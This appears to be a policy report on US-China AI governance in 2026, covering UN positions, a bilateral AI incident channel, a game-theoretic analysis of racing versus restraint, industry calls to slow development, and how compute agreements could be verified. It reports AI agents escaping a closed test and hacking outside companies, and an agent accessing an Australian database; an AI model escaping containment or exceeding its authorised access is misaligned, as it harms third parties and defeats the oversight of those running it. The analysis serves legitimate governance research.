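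China's July 2026 position paper to a UN body on the security of information technology would make a hardware cap harder to agree on. In it, China asserted that every country has the right to choose its own path for developing AI and opposed "technological monopolies and exclusive arrangements", according to a summary in the state newspaper Global Times (Tao and Sun, 2026, *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN*).

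The claim is partly a defence against American pressure, but it also gives any government that makes it grounds to reject a cap it has not accepted. The "equal AI sovereignty" in the headline would give every country the same right to develop AI, however many chips it has, but would not change how chips are distributed.

The United States has therefore explicitly refused limits, at least on AI in general, while China's refusal is inferred. A Chinese official could accept a negotiated cap without contradicting these statements, but an American official would have to reconcile the cap with the president's speech.

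### Inspection

At the Security Council in September 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that countries that do not trust one another need agreements they can verify, and that verification requires new technology, as it did for nuclear weapons. Panama's foreign minister asked the Council to promote independent auditing of AI systems. Ma and Kratsios spoke later in the meeting, and neither mentioned verification.

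An international inspectorate would clearly be a form of the "centralized control" that Kratsios rejected. Giving foreign inspectors a right to enter data centres would also give them a power over American AI companies that Washington has not claimed for its own evaluators. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, evaluates models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release under voluntary agreements with the companies.

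China has come slightly closer to accepting outside checks. Its July position paper called for a global "testing and evaluation standard and system" to grade the cybersecurity risks of large AI models. Under such a system, each country could run the same tests on its own models in its own laboratories and publish only the results. Other states would learn something without any foreigner entering a Chinese facility. Alternatively, an international body could run the tests, but China would then have to hand over its models or provide access to them. Tao and Sun do not report which version China has in mind.

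Whether an outside body runs the test matters for subordination, because only then would anyone else gain authority in China. It matters much less for a compute norm, because both versions of the test examine models, and a finished model's score is little evidence of how many chips a country has or where it keeps them.

### Redistribution and two ideas of sovereignty

Demands for a fairer distribution of computing power come mostly from developing countries. Algeria's foreign minister told the Security Council that Africa has 18% of the world's population but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data. The United States and China both say they want developing countries to have AI, but neither accepts that those countries have a claim on its hardware.

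The United States offers to sell AI technology to other countries. Kratsios told the Council that it would help allies and trading partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems with secure American technology", with an export programme for complete packages of AI technology. CSIS describes this as an attempt to set standards in practice by spreading American products. In the same speech, Kratsios listed "social equity" among the "ideological fixations" that obstruct progress. Since fairness is one of the main grounds for a duty to share, his remark comes close to an explicit refusal of redistribution.

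Customers cannot be sure that access will continue. When the US administration moved on 12 June 2026 to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, European lawmakers renewed their calls for digital independence.

Thirteen days later Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic growth, answered such calls for the administration. He criticised "digital sovereignty", by which he meant trying to build every layer of the technology within a country's own borders. He instead recommended "innovation sovereignty", which he defined as "the ability to contribute to tomorrow's breakthroughs".

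Under this definition, a country with few chips can be sovereign if its entrepreneurs and researchers work with trusted partners. This is partly true, since no country, including the United States, has the entire supply chain within its borders. But the definition also makes the location of hardware seem unimportant, which suits the United States because it has most of the hardware. Location probably matters to researchers who could suddenly lose access to hardware in another country.

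At the Geneva Dialogue, Jia defined digital sovereignty differently, as the right of countries to choose AI products independently, without anyone coercing them into taking sides. A government with this right could, for instance, buy Chinese chips without fearing American retaliation. However, the right would not help a government that cannot afford AI products.

China mostly offers poorer countries training, cooperation and software. Ma promised 200 capacity-building programmes on AI and the digital economy. In July 2026 China's economic planning agency released an action plan for international cooperation on AI, with computing as one of its eight areas. Chinese companies also publish models that anyone can download, which spreads AI abroad without using up Chinese chips.

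When Chinese officials call for fairer access to hardware, they are largely asking for an end to export controls. Ma urged countries to reject broken supply chains and "high fences around a small yard", an allusion to the American policy of strict controls on a few technologies. Ending the controls might help many countries, but China would be one of the main beneficiaries, since it could buy more chips without having to share them.

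China does not offer in any of these speeches or proposals to cap its own hardware, open its data centres to inspectors or give other countries a fixed share of its computing power. It accepts the UN as a forum but has not committed itself to any decision such a forum might make about compute.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The two governments have been more willing to make promises to each other. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a group of specialists assessed the "uncertain promise" of the new consultation channels. A more hopeful commentary from Fudan University (2026) argued that the Beijing meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic dialogue between the two countries.

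A specific proposal followed on 20 September in Manhattan, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested to Vice Premier He Lifeng that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Bessent wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency", but he presented the idea as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

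Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the talks had excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. China Daily's account of the day, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), had one sentence on AI and did not mention the American proposal.

Within a week the leaders had accepted it. On the night of 25 September, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Superintelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities, but here it is Trump's preferred name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both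 governments confirmed the incident channel and faster work on military crisis communications.

| Meeting | What the two sides accepted on AI | Public record | AI hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 20 September | Further talks | Remarks to reporters and a brief Chinese account | Export controls excluded |
| Washington, 25 September | A dialogue and an incident channel | A White House fact sheet and a separate Chinese summary | Absent from the reported terms |
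| Shenzhen, 19 November | "Minimum guardrails" and a human role in military decisions | News reports and a television interview with Bessent | Absent from the reported terms |

The United States and China describe the Washington agreement differently, and even their names for it differ. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the White House said the leaders had chosen the term "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". None of the accounts mentions a joint text with obligations for either side. Greer said the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments".

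Bessent described a larger agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that he expected the dialogue to cover assessing advanced models before deployment and maintaining human oversight. The Chinese summary of the Washington agreement listed neither subject, so the larger agenda may be only American.

The incident channel also lacks working rules. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it, what would count as a serious incident or what the recipient of a warning should do. Suppose an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital network. China might mistake the intrusion for an attack, a danger Christopher LaRoche has raised in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Washington could prevent the mistake with a quick warning, but it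 would be admitting fault and might reveal what the agent can do. Without an agreed threshold, officials could easily decide that the incident did not count as serious.

Such cases are realistic, since the OpenAI agent that accessed the Australian database did so during an internal exercise.

An incident warning resembles a disclosure rule, but it reports an event and doesn't have to reveal anything about chips or large training runs. It also doesn't subordinate any government, since each one decides what to send.

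It is unclear whether the dialogue has met. The White House promised the "next meeting" by November, which suggests it counted the September talks as the first. In his November speech, Bessent said the two countries had "begun that important work by establishing a new dialogue", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later there was still no public date for the next exchange. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but reports of their meeting do not mention a separate session of the dialogue.

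In Shenzhen, the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The article does not explain what the guardrails are. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers an interview the next day in which Bessent gave some detail. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always have a part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then said more narrowly that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

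The first version would apply to a drone selecting a target, while the second might apply only to the order that starts an offensive. The word "involved" is vague because it could describe an officer who must approve each strike or one who merely watches a screen. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

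Meanwhile the United States continued to set its own rules on hardware. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, was still the most advanced that China could buy under licence, and that Trump had taken a "very firm line". The leaders may therefore have discussed chips, but the reports mention no negotiated change.

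### Do they refuse all restraint, or only restraint by others?

One plausible reading of this record is that both powers refuse any serious restraint and make gestures instead. Nothing they reportedly agreed to in 2026 would stop either of them from installing a chip or training a model, and the promises are vague enough that it would be hard to show that either had broken them.

Bessent's argument supports this reading. He said American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that believes its safety depends on being ahead has little reason to accept a limit that might let its rival catch up.

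On the other reading, both countries would accept restraint if they negotiated it directly as equals, without a vote by the other 191 UN members. This fits the events of September 2026 well, when the United States twice rejected global governance at the UN and then accepted an AI channel with China, all within four days. Guterres had just asked the countries leading in AI to share information about emerging safety risks, and the channel would let two of them do a little of that. Even in his 2025 speech, Kratsios did not reject all cooperation, since he mentioned "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen."

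China's behaviour is also consistent with this reading. Xi said in Washington that AI should remain "under human control", much as Ma had at the UN a year earlier. China supports universal forums in its speeches, but it took the chance to discuss AI with the United States alone.

The word "equals" is the weak point, because the United States has far more computing power than China and decides which American chips China may buy. It also kept its export controls out of the September talks. Beijing would see a hardware agreement on these terms as a way to preserve the American lead. Washington may be saving the controls to bargain with later, but Bessent gave no sign of this in his remarks after Shenzhen.

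A more modest version of the second reading is easier to defend. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, suggested that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could hinder even that. The incident channel is a step of this kind and could make later agreements easier, but no further steps may follow.

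On the available evidence, the United States and China will accept some limits on how they use AI, at least in words, and some duty to warn each other when it goes wrong. They have not accepted any limit on how much hardware they have, and a pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions does not impose one. The preference for direct negotiation helps explain why they made promises to each other that the United States would not make at the UN, but on compute the more pessimistic reading has been right so far.

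Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A joint text defining a serious incident would be good evidence that they want negotiated restraint. An agreement to discuss both countries' chips and data centres would be much stronger evidence.

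## The case for refusing, premise by premise

American and Chinese officials have rarely explained in full why their AI hardware should stay free of outside control. Strategists and AI companies have supplied most of the reasoning. Put together, their claims make an argument with four premises:

1. A country's AI capacity decides its military and economic rank.
2. Its compute decides its AI capacity.
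3. Rivals would cheat on an agreement about compute, or gain more from it.
4. Falling behind would do more harm than racing.

If all four are true, a government that accepts limits on its chips gives up the main source of its power for a promise it cannot trust. The argument works best against limit rules and inspection. It is much weaker against access rules, because donating the roughly 285 chips that would meet Gitau's estimate of African demand would not change a government's rank.

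### Does AI capacity decide national rank?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the boldest case that it does. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect AI agents to do the work of skilled employees, so a country with more chips would in effect have a larger workforce. They also think AI might produce "superweapons", such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure, or a way to find the submarines that carry a rival's nuclear missiles. A state that could disarm its rivals this way would have what they call a strategic monopoly.

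The best evidence so far comes from computer security. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month with the company's Mythos Preview model than in all of 2025. An intelligence agency with the same model could have exploited such bugs instead of fixing them.

But a country that finds flaws a few months before a rival is still far from dominating it. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal lead in models would become military domination. Domination also requires factories, energy, engineers and allies, which a better model does not immediately supply. Anthropic partly agrees, since it counts domestic adoption of AI, sales abroad and political stability as separate fronts of the competition.

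It is therefore reasonable to treat AI as a major source of national power, but the claim that it will override all the others is still a forecast. Bauschard also challenges the argument by asking why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became strong enough to make everything else irrelevant.

### Does compute decide AI capacity?

Anthropic describes the competition as "in large part a race for compute". Models have improved for over a decade mainly because developers used more compute, and talent and data are of little use without enough chips. More compute also lets researchers run more experiments, which helps them find better algorithms.

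However, the United States has a far smaller lead over China in AI models than in hardware. It has about seven times as much AI hardware as China, according to Epoch AI. But in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, which, according to a commentary by the research institute LawAI, matched recent American reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. In May 2026 Anthropic described the American lead as "at least several months".

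Anthropic attributes the small gap to Chinese talent, evasion of export controls, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. It believes stricter policies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. This explanation defends only part of the premise, because if a follower can copy much of what a leader discovers, extra chips give the leader a head start that it has to keep renewing.

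The premise is better supported for the amount of AI a country can use than for the quality of its best model. Someone who copies a model still needs chips to run it, and seven times as many chips can run roughly seven times as many copies. The extra copies could matter a great deal if AI agents replace workers or search for software flaws around the clock.

A strong link between compute and capacity also supports the other side of the debate. If compute mattered little, states would lose little by accepting a cap on hardware, but the cap would hardly slow AI. The more compute matters, the more a state gives up by accepting a cap, and the more it gains from a cap on its rival.

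### Would a rival cheat, or gain more?

States can distrust each other's hardware even if none of them wants a conflict. Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), described how the steps a state takes to protect itself often threaten other states, which then arm in response. He thought the dilemma was worst when attack was easier than defence and nobody could tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

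AI hardware is very hard to classify as defensive or offensive, because the same data centre can train a medical model and then a hacking model. Whether attack is easier than defence is less clear. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage in cyberattacks on infrastructure, since they need to find only one flaw while defenders must fix them all. The Firefox example suggests that defenders can do well if they get the model first, but that is also a reason to want to be ahead.

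In these conditions, Hendrycks and colleagues consider a voluntary halt implausible. Armed forces want the dangerous capabilities that are supposed to trigger the halt, and each side would keep developing AI for fear that the other was doing so in secret. They call a treaty without a way to detect cheating "toothless".

Robert Keohane was more hopeful about cooperation in general. In *After Hegemony* (1984), he argued that states can cooperate without a world government because institutions give them information about one another and make agreements easier to negotiate. Institutions also give each state a reputation to protect, so a government that will need its partners again has a reason to keep its word.

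This reasoning assumes that the cheated state can retaliate later. If a few months of secret training could bring permanent dominance, a cheater would have little to fear. Anthropic wants the United States to stay ahead, but it rejects the idea of a race with a finish line and expects a continuing contest for advantage. If Anthropic is right, Keohane's reasons for keeping agreements apply to AI too.

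A state might refuse a deal even if nobody would break it. Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that states worry about relative gains, meaning who gains more, because a partner may later become an enemy. He expressed a state's satisfaction with a deal as U = V − k(W − V), where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's and k is how much the state cares about the gap. A deal that gives the state 5 and its partner 10 is worth 5 to the state if k is 0, but nothing if k is 1.

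Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that concern about relative gains is strongest between two states and fades quickly as more states are involved. A state that refuses a deal with one partner may fall behind all the others that accept it. The argument is reassuring for India or France, but less so for the United States and China, because each has only one rival of comparable importance in AI.

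Concern about relative gains makes it hard to choose the terms of a hardware limit. A freeze at present levels would preserve the sevenfold American advantage. An equal cap would remove it, either by letting China build until it caught up or by forcing the United States to retire most of its chips. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib 2026) argues that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. It proposes that the United States threaten to throttle trade to give China a reason to agree to a mutual deal. Beijing might instead take such a threat as proof that it needs its own chips.

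### Is falling behind worse than racing?

During the Cold War, some Americans said they would be "better dead than Red". Hendrycks and colleagues fear that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI rather than lose to a rival. They contrast this with the first atomic test in 1945, which some scientists had worried would ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of that at three in a million.

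*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this pressure. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and each chooses how careful to be. Taking more care slows a team down, but the more care the winner has taken, the lower the chance of disaster. The danger tends to rise with the number of teams and with the enmity between them, meaning how bad each would find a rival's success.

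In the model, teams may also take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. A team that might otherwise stay careful may cut corners if it learns that a rival is close behind. This is a real objection to some disclosure rules. But the model has no agreement for teams to keep, so it leaves out the main benefit of disclosure, which is evidence that others are complying.

Anthropic agrees that a close race would make companies release models faster and governments less willing to regulate them. Its solution is a larger American lead, which would give American developers time to be careful. But China fears that lead most, and trying to secure it could speed up the race.

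Racing also risks conflict between states, even if no one loses control of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage a rival project that seems close to dominance, first with hackers or insiders and perhaps eventually with missiles. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that a winner-takes-all view of AI raises the risk of conflict between the United States and China, possibly over Taiwan.

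Falling behind is also seriously harmful, particularly if a hostile dictatorship wins the race. But this premise is the weakest of the four, because it compares two dangers that nobody can measure well, and because the winner may suffer the catastrophe too.

### A two-state game

A simple game with illustrative numbers shows when racing would be rational. Two states each decide whether to race or restrain themselves. The prize is worth 10. They share it equally if both restrain themselves or both race, but a lone racer takes all of it. Each state loses 100 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. The probability of a catastrophe is zero if neither races, q if one does and p if both do.

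Each state's expected payoff is its share of the prize minus 100 times the probability of catastrophe. For example, if that probability is 4% when one state races (q) and 8% when both do (p), a state that races alone expects 10 − 4 = 6 and the state that holds back expects 0 − 4 = −4. If both race, each expects 5 − 8 = −3.

| Risks | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | A state's best choice |
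|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 4%, p = 8% | 5 | 6 | −4 | −3 | Race, whatever the other does |
| q = 6%, p = 9% | 5 | 4 | −6 | −4 | Do the same as the other |
| q = 6%, p = 12% | 5 | 4 | −6 | −7 | Restrain, whatever the other does |

With risks of 4% and 8%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whether the other races (−3 rather than −4) or not (6 rather than 5). But if both race, each gets −3, when each would have got 5 if neither had raced.

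With 6% and 9%, each state prefers to do what the other does, whether that is racing or holding back, so this is an assurance game. Restraint is stable once both states expect it, and a state should hold back if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. A treaty could help just by making each state that confident.

With 6% and 12%, restraint is better in every case, and neither state needs a treaty to choose it.

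In each of these results, racing gains a state 5, by raising its share of the prize either from 5 to 10 or from 0 to 5. Racing is worthwhile only if the state's own decision to race adds less than 5 percentage points to the risk. That added risk is q if the other state restrains itself and p − q if it races. A government can therefore believe the race is very dangerous and still join it. If a rival's racing already created a 30% risk and joining raised it to 33%, joining would be the better choice.

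Fear of falling behind greatly weakens the case for restraint. Suppose a state that restrains itself alone also loses 20 because the winner dominates it. With risks of 6% and 12%, restraint is no longer the better choice whatever the rival does, and a state needs to be more than 95% sure that its rival will hold back before doing so itself. Concern for relative gains can weaken the case even more. In Grieco's formula, any k above 0.1 makes racing the better choice at these risks, whatever the rival does.

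Repetition helps cooperation, as Keohane's theory would suggest. Suppose the states play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and any cheating leads both to race from then on. A state that cheats gains 1 in that round and loses 8 in every later one. The states can sustain restraint if each expects at least a one-in-nine chance that any given round will be followed by another. This works only if the victim notices the cheating and can still respond.

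The game leaves out at least three important things:

- **Unequal leads.** Suppose an agreement divided the prize 8 to 2 in favour of the leader. With q at 6%, the weaker state would get 2 by complying and 4 by racing alone, so it would cheat. It needs a share of at least 4, which supports Goldstein and Salib's view of China.
- **Many players.** Two governments might restrain themselves while a third country races. Companies within one country also race against one another.
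- **Disagreement over p.** If one state believes the risks are 4% and 8% while the other believes they are 6% and 12%, the confident state races and the worried one holds back. A state that reveals its fear may therefore invite its rival to exploit it.

The game shows that the case for refusing a limit depends on particular beliefs about risk. Better evidence about those risks could therefore change a government's best choice, even if its rival became no more trustworthy. The game cannot show which row describes the world, because governments disagree about the risks far more than these examples assume.

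### Interests at home

The game treats a state as a single decision-maker, but some people within each country gain from racing even if the country loses. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the story of a race serves the technology companies that promote it. It describes how Wang placed a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Donald Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", the day after attending his inauguration in January 2025. Yet within two months Wang had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns that a bid for AI monopoly would provoke sabotage.

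Nvidia has an interest in more compute because a limit on hardware would directly reduce its sales. In September 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued against a slowdown, saying "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

Money already committed adds to the pressure. If the $670 billion of American AI clusters expected in 2026 lasts five years, leaving it idle for one year would waste about $134 billion. But during a slowdown, companies could train fewer new models and use the chips to serve customers instead. Investors therefore have more reason to oppose a cap on hardware than a cap on training compute.

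Military secrecy makes governments wary of disclosing their computing power, as well as of limiting it. Anthropic reports that China's armed forces already use DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, so an inspector checking a commercial developer's machines might learn about military work. A rival could also use a list of data centres to choose targets. These concerns are a better reason to hide what a large data centre is doing than where it is, since satellites can easily spot the largest ones. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend some transparency about data centres, because a state that can see its rival's projects is less likely to attack one by mistake.

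Voters are not the main obstacle in the United States. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October 2026 poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly.

### The industry's calls for a slowdown

In 2026, many people who profit from the race to build AI asked for help to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces this change to a series of events. In April, Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed test and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

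A week later, employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI if that ever became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, but its statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

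By September, Amodei thought that point had come. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, which could outrun people's ability to control it. And a more capable swarm like the one in the Hugging Face incident might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees.
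2. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all publicly agreed within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026), and the US and Chinese governments did not join in either (Parekh, *'All Together Now' in AI*, 2026).

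These statements are good evidence against the claim that racing is the smaller danger, since they come from people with inside knowledge and a financial reason to play down the risk. The same people do not reject the rest of the case for refusing. Amodei wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants to keep export controls on China.

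Critics replied that the proposals serve the companies that are already ahead. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to have regulation written for their own benefit.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) considers Amodei sincere but points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and would benefit from every proposal in Amodei's essay. Laws requiring the tests that Anthropic already runs would impose new costs mainly on its competitors. Karpf also doubts that outside evaluators would stay independent. If they were paid much less than the staff beside them, they would eventually apply for jobs at the company. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors work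 inside banks because the government requires it.

Karpf's criticism is strongest on who should write and enforce the rules. It is weaker as an argument that a slowdown is unnecessary, because a policy can benefit Anthropic and still reduce a real danger. Limits on the pace of development would also have downsides for Anthropic, especially if they applied to its most advanced work.

Anthropic partly met Sacks's challenge on 30 November. It delayed the initial training of a new model by six weeks and, as an experiment, will wait 14 days before using new models to improve later ones. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers these steps useful but small. In the group's model, the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a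 slight underestimate. The 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept it in place, delaying fully automated AI research by about two weeks.

Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about China. He thinks making superintelligence safe will require a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead, so the United States will probably need an international agreement. He recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

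The value of such a pause depends on how Chinese leaders see the risks. If they would restrain themselves once they trusted the United States to do the same, a pause could give them that assurance. If they believe that racing is better whatever the United States does, a pause would give them time to catch up. Lifland's plan would limit how far they could catch up by allowing the United States to resume, but American officials would have to recognise in time that China was still racing.

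## Whether an agreement on computing power could be checked

A government can respond to a rival that breaks an agreement only if it finds out about the breach. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. Governments can do some of this alone, with satellites and spies, but the rest requires the state under inspection to provide evidence that others can test.

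A rule on compute could require checks on four things:

- **Chip stocks.** How many AI chips a country has, and who owns them.
- **Sites.** Where its data centres are, and how large.
- **Training runs.** How much computation went into a model, and with what data and methods.
- **Uses.** What people do with a model after training.

Outsiders can learn a good deal about chips and buildings from sales records and satellite images, but very little about what happens inside the machines unless the owner cooperates. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by the research organisation RAND, also distinguishes checking what a state has declared from searching for what it has left out. Inspectors can visit every declared site without learning that another is missing from the list.

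### Training thresholds in FLOP

Laws and proposals usually define a large training run by its total FLOP, which developers can estimate before they start:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four to work out how to correct the parameter. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations (FLOP). *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) lists 3.14 × 10²³ for GPT-3.

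The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for its notification duty. The other common figure, 10²⁶, comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) notes that the order required reports on models above that threshold only temporarily; President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California put the same figure in a state law on frontier models later that year. None of these thresholds limits how much computing power a developer may use.

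A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days. An H100 has a theoretical speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. At that rate, one chip would complete about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days (7.8 million seconds). If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, the run would draw about 45 megawatts.

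The table repeats the calculation for the B200, from Nvidia's next generation. It assumes a theoretical speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the same 40% and 2 kilowatts per chip.

| Training run | H100s for 90 days | Power | B200s for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 45 MW | 14,000 | 29 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 1,400 | 2.9 MW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.45 MW | 140 | 0.29 MW |

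A developer willing to wait a year needs only about a quarter as many chips. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast, halves that number. Satellites can photograph buildings, but a threshold in FLOP therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed size of building.

### Why high thresholds are easier to watch

Sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, are the easiest to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, explain that such sites can be recognised by their cooling equipment. A data centre of this size fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs large chillers or rows of cooling towers, which are rare on such a small building. A program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones.

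A site with 1,000 H100 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container and draws about as much electricity as a mid-sized business, of which there are millions.

By this measure, the 10²⁶ run in the table would be visible from above whichever chip it used. The 10²⁵ run would be too small to find reliably, and the 10²⁴ run could take place almost anywhere. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single piece of open research, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

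This assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range that includes the 32,000 chips in the example. Hiding more than 100,000 would be difficult. To be confident of catching a determined cheat by these methods, a state would need a threshold of at least 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a 90-day run.

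Ownership records help fill the gap. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is a small share of the world's chips, but enough for about 30 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few factories make the processors and memory. If inspectors tracked every chip from the factory to its data centre, they would have to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began. Sellers do not track chips this closely now, as the scale of smuggling into China shows.

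### Checking what the chips have done

Many later designs derive from Shavit's 2023 paper, which proposed a system where software built into each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a record of every training run, including its data and settings, so that inspectors could confirm that the run would have produced those weights. Chip-producing countries would track sales to stop anyone from building up a secret stock.

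Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips rather than every one. Suppose the world has ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A 30-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy about 1,300 of them at full speed, and 95% of those would have saved at least one fingerprint. A chip picked at random would then have about a 1 in 8,200 chance of containing evidence of the run.

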